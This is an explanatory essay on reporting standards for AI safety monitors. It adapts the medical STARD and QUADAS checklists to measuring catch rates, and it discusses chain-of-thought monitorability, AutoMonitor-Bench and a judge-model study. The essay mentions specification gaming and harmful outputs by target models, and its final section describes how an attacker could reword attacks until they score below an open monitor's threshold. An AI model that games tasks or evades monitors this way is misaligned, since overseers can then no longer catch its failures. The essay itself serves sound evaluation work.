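*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) selects indicators that developers could publish about monitors of written reasoning. These indicators include the monitor's detection rate and its uplift, which is the gain from reading the reasoning as well as the actions. Several developers already disclose both, but there is no standardised benchmark for the detection rate. Uplift compares monitoring with and without the reasoning on the same model, so the model's susceptibility cannot distort it, but it still depends on how much of its reasoning the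 model writes down.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates the monitor's skill from the visibility of the failure more directly. Xu measures how different a model's transcripts are when it misbehaves and when it doesn't, using the total variation distance. The distance is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time cannot exceed this limit:

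highest possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × distance

Since balanced accuracy equals (1 + *J*) ÷ 2, the limit also means that *J* cannot exceed the distance. Suppose 30% of a model's bad transcripts contain a telltale line and the rest look exactly like good ones. The distance is 0.3, and the best monitor flags only the transcripts with that line. It has a catch rate of 30%, a specificity of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 65%. A monitor that scores 60% on this model is close to the limit, while one that scores 70% on a model with a limit of 95% is far below it.

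Xu tested nine language models as monitors on artificial data leaks with a known distance. When the distance was 1, a 20-line program identified every case correctly, but the monitors averaged only 60.9%. The evidence was in the transcripts, so the low score was due to the monitors failing to detect it. This calculation only works for cases built so that the distance is known. For real transcripts, evaluators can only set a lower bound on the distance, which is the highest *J* that any monitor has achieved on the same cases.

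## What a monitor study should report: the STARD standard

If a study leaves out the counts behind its percentages, readers cannot standardise a monitor's catch rate or work out how many attacks get past it. Medical researchers had the same problem with studies of diagnostic tests. In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), a checklist of 25 items that every study of a test's accuracy should report. More than 200 journals have adopted it, according to *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016).

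### STARD and its AI version

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) expanded the list to 30 items. Part of the reason was that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties", so readers need to know how researchers obtained them. This applies equally to monitors.

The STARD items follow the order of a scientific paper. The methods items cover how researchers found and chose patients, how they ran the test being evaluated (the index test), how they established who was ill, and whether the people running the index test knew the diagnoses or the people making the diagnoses knew the index test results. The results items include how severe the disease was in patients who had it, what other conditions the remaining patients had, a two-by-two table, and confidence intervals. The 2015 revision added the study's hypotheses, because researchers who never state one can more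 easily interpret their results generously.

Bossuyt and colleagues also expect every report to include a flow diagram showing how many patients entered the study, how many dropped out at each stage and why. In the earlier example of 500 scanned patients, the diagram would show that only 40 of the 400 with a normal result had a biopsy.

The version for AI tests, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025), has 40 items. *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of software that detects AI-written text, paraphrases them and counts 14 as new and four as modified. Authors now also have to state where their data came from, who labelled the data and with what expertise, how the developers trained and tested the AI, and whether the test data resemble the population the AI is meant for. They list exclusions separately for participants and for data, because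 an eligible patient's scan may be too blurred to use.

### Good reporting and good design

A study can satisfy the whole checklist and still be badly designed. Researchers who compare patients with advanced cancer to healthy volunteers have reported their patients properly if they say that is what they did. Reviewers judge the design with a separate tool, the University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2*, which has questions on patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. They answer each question with yes, no or unclear, then rate the risk of bias in each area as high, low or unclear. The cancer study would get a "no" on the question of whether the researchers avoided a case-control design.

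*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) has since revised the tool. Reviewers now first describe the ideal trial for their question, and they rate each accuracy estimate instead of the study as a whole. Rating each estimate separately would suit monitors. For example, Anthropic's miss rates for auto mode on real actions and on synthetic data leaks describe the same monitor but have quite different weaknesses.

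### Whether the checklist improved reporting

Reporting improved slightly after the 2003 STARD list appeared. Evaluations that Bossuyt and colleagues cite found that studies reported a mean of 1.4 more items than before (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2).

Requiring the checklist may do more than recommending it. The journal *Radiology* made it compulsory in 2016. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared 39 of the journal's accuracy studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019, scoring each on 29 of the checklist's items. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5, and the average gain was 2.2 items.

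| Reported in *Radiology* | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| How the series of patients was formed | 56% | 93% |
| Whether those establishing the diagnosis knew the test result | 26% | 37% |
| How missing data were handled | 31% | 22% |
| Two-by-two table | 5% | 11% |

The flow diagram alone accounts for about a quarter of the average gain. Of the 27 later studies, 24 still omitted the two-by-two table, from which readers can calculate almost everything else.

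Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that the share of studies with flow diagrams rose from 21% to 50% over the same years in *European Radiology*, which endorsed STARD without requiring it. That is about half the rise in *Radiology*.

These scores are also poor evidence of a study's quality. Stahl and colleagues stress that they rated the reporting, not the methods. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, argue that the checklists are guidance for people writing papers. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, adds that nobody has validated them as measures of quality and that a total score gives every item equal weight. Omitting the registration number therefore lowers a study's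 score as much as omitting the two-by-two table.

### The items in monitor terms

A monitor study doesn't need all 40 items of STARD-AI. The ones below cover most of what can distort a catch rate.

| In a diagnostic study | In a monitor study |
|---|---|
| Where the patients came from and who was eligible | Sources of the attacks and of the harmless traffic, and the reasons for excluding any |
| Results of earlier tests | Target model and exact version, its system prompt and tools, and its susceptibility without the monitor |
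| Index test | Monitor's version and prompt, and whether it read requests, responses, reasoning, actions or activations |
| Cut-off for a positive result | Threshold, the false-positive rate it was meant to give, and when the evaluator fixed it |
| Reference standard | Who or what decided that a case was harmful, and how often that judge is wrong |
| Blinding | Whether the reviewers knew the monitor's verdict |
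| Missing and indeterminate results | Cases that nobody checked, and cases on which the monitor or the judge gave no verdict |
| Severity of disease, and other conditions | Results by type of attack and by type of harmless text |
| Two-by-two table and precision | Counts for each target model, with confidence intervals |

STARD has no item that corresponds exactly to a target model's susceptibility. The closest one covers how researchers identified their patients, including by the results of previous tests. It is similar because the target model's refusals act like an earlier test.

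The date the evaluator fixed the threshold matters because it is easy to adjust a monitor until it does well on the test set. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), Chen, Lu and Simonetti, statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, advise developers to freeze the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data. For a monitor built from a language model, the algorithm includes the prompt and any filters that run after the model.

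Chen and colleagues also warn that some of the images a device rejects as poor quality may be difficult cases. They suggest recalculating accuracy with every rejected case counted as an error. Suppose a monitor receives 100 failures, flags 80, passes 10 and gives no verdict on 10 because the transcripts are too long. Its catch rate is 89% if the evaluator excludes the 10 without a verdict and 80% if the evaluator counts them as misses. If only the first figure is reported, a monitor could improve its score relative to other monitors by returning no verdict more often.

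### A flow diagram from attempts to leaks

The following invented study shows what a monitor's flow diagram would contain.

1. The evaluator collects 1,050 attacks and removes 50 duplicates.
2. The target model receives the remaining 1,000 with no monitor in place. A judge labels 300 of the outcomes harmful and 680 harmless, and gives no verdict on 20.
3. The monitor reads the 300 harmful cases. It flags 210, passes 80 and runs out of time on 10.
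4. The monitor also reads the 680 attacks that failed. It flags 340 and passes 340.
5. The 80 harmful cases that the monitor passed are leaks. So are the 10 it never finished, if the system lets such cases through.

The target model's susceptibility is 30% if none of the 20 unlabelled outcomes were harmful and 32% if all of them were. The monitor's conditional catch rate is 72% (210 of 290) if the evaluator ignores every unresolved case and 66% (210 of 320) if the evaluator counts them all as leaks. Its catch rate over all labelled attacks, whether or not they worked, is 56%. A reader can calculate all of these figures from the diagram but can't recover the others from the 72% alone.

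A study should show harmless traffic in a separate diagram, because the 680 failed attacks don't represent ordinary requests. The diagram for a study of live traffic would start with transcripts instead of attacks. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, it would include 98,000 unflagged ones that nobody read.

### AutoMonitor-Bench against the list

AutoMonitor-Bench, in which Yang and colleagues compare 22 language models as monitors, is a useful test case for the list because its methods section is fairly detailed. The benchmark pairs 1,505 bad responses with 1,505 good responses to the same tasks. The bad responses are safety violations, answers swayed by a misleading cue, and cases of specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to look successful.

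| Item | What Yang and colleagues report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | Sources, categories and the cues used | Number of candidate cases discarded |
| Harmless cases | A good response to each of the same tasks | Ordinary traffic |
| Target models | Names, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 for the cued questions | Exact versions of several models |
| Susceptibility | Nothing | How often each model misbehaved |
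| What the monitor read | Task and response, sometimes with reasoning, and both monitor prompts in full | |
| Threshold | A yes-or-no verdict under each prompt | When they settled on the prompts |
| Reference standard | Known answers, existing labels and two annotators | Rate of disagreement, and any blinding |
| Subgroups | Results by category and by prompt | Results by target model |
| Precision | Number of cases in each category | Confidence intervals |
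| Flow diagram | None | |

The missing confidence intervals matter little. The smallest category has 438 bad responses, so the sampling error in a monitor's miss rate is at most about 5 percentage points either way, and readers can calculate it from the counts.

The discarded cases are a bigger problem. The researchers tried each cued question up to five times and dropped it if they did not get the responses they needed. If they needed one good and one bad response from the same model, a question on which the model misbehaves half the time would have a 94% chance of being included, compared with 10% for a question on which it misbehaves 2% of the time. The benchmark would then contain few of the rare failures that matter most with a well-behaved model. For specification gaming, the researchers kept a response only if both annotators agreed and it contrasted clearly with the good response.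 Leaving out ambiguous cases tends to make any test look more accurate than it is.

The reference standard also varies by category. Some of the safety cases come from a public dataset in which people marked the better of two chatbot replies, and the benchmark uses those preferences to decide which reply is bad. But people can prefer one reply even when both are harmless or both are harmful. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence, false alarms on safety cases rose sharply. They attribute this to over-interpretation, but some of those alarms may have been correct.

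STARD-AI's item on the annotators' expertise would have exposed an inconsistency too. The main text describes the annotators of specification gaming as "independent domain experts", while the appendix attributes all the annotation to two PhD students trained in psychology and data science. The tasks they judged included software engineering, workplace safety and medical etiquette.

Despite this, the benchmark can still rank monitors, since all 22 were tested on the same cases. But an operator can't use it to estimate how many of a particular model's failures any of them would miss.

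### A judge model tested like a diagnostic test

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* shows that the medical format can work for a language model that labels text. Koyar Afrasyab, the physician who wrote it, tested whether a prompt could stop models from giving confident medical advice on too little information. GPT-5.4-nano labeled the responses. The three physicians who checked this judge saw only the case and the response, not the judge's label, the model's name or the prompt.

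For one set of 72 responses, Afrasyab chose cases likely to contain unsafe advice without looking at any judge's labels. The physicians could assess 66 of them. The published rates imply this table:

| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 6 | 27 |
| Judge: safe | 0 | 33 |

The judge's sensitivity is 100%, but with only six unsafe cases the confidence interval starts at 61%. Its specificity is 55%. If the six responses that the physicians could not assess were all unsafe and the judge had passed them, its sensitivity would be 50%. Readers can do this calculation only because Afrasyab reported the missing cases.

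Afrasyab also disclosed that one physician's ratings for a different set were unusable. That reviewer had called 88% of the responses unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90. If the paper had mentioned only "blinded physicians", readers could not have known that the reference standard had partly failed.

The main result, the prompt's reduction in unsafe answers, was 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and 13.1 with Claude Sonnet 5. The two judges' rates of unsafe answers differed by 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5 points for Grok 4.3, which is another reason to report a judge's error rates for each target model. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a table of these error rates, with intervals, based on 600 human-labelled responses, although the rates are described as preliminary.

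One paper by one author is weak evidence that others would use the format well. Afrasyab's company funded the work, and Afrasyab filled in the checklist, which gives the number of limitations as nine, though the paper lists eight. Someone other than the author should check a completed checklist against the paper.

### Attackers, and models that change

Some of these items could help an attacker. An attacker could reuse the attacks listed as missed or, if able to run the same open-weight monitor, reword an attack until it scored below the published threshold.

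The threshold is the easier of the two to deal with. Readers learn more from the false-positive rate the evaluator aimed for and the harmless prompts used to set the threshold than from a cut-off of 0.83 on a scale that only one monitor uses. An attacker can't work out what score to stay under from the target rate or the prompts. An evaluator can also publish the number of misses of each type without their text.

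Attackers can learn of a weakness even from the numbers. Karne's results for Llama Guard 3 on indirect requests are useful to somebody planning a misleading request. But an attacker can often find the weakness by trial and error, while an operator who sees only a good overall score may rely on the guard for years. Publishing seems better in most cases, perhaps after a delay to let operators respond.

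*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. It lets developers withhold details that are too risky to publish if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. A similar reviewer could inspect a monitor's missed attacks and confirm the counts. Yang and colleagues instead plan to review every request for their benchmark's full data, because someone could use the examples to train a model to misbehave.

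Keeping up with AI is a harder problem. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* described the plans for STARD-AI in 2021, and the guideline appeared four years later. A 2026 review, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, lists two limitations of STARD-AI: AI may outpace it, and its length may discourage authors from using it. A monitor's results can go out of date much sooner, because one update to the target model can move a probe's false-positive rate far from the intended value.

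*AUDIT-AI* faces a version of this problem because the companies that sell text detectors do not disclose how they develop them. It plans to score all its documents within 14 days and record each detector's version. A developer could go further by keeping a stored set of attacks, harmless prompts and human labels, and rerunning the tests with every release of the model or the monitor. Only the versions, susceptibility, threshold and counts in the report would then need updating. The developer would still have to add new attacks each time and report the results for those attacks separately, so that readers can tell a weaker monitor from a harder test.
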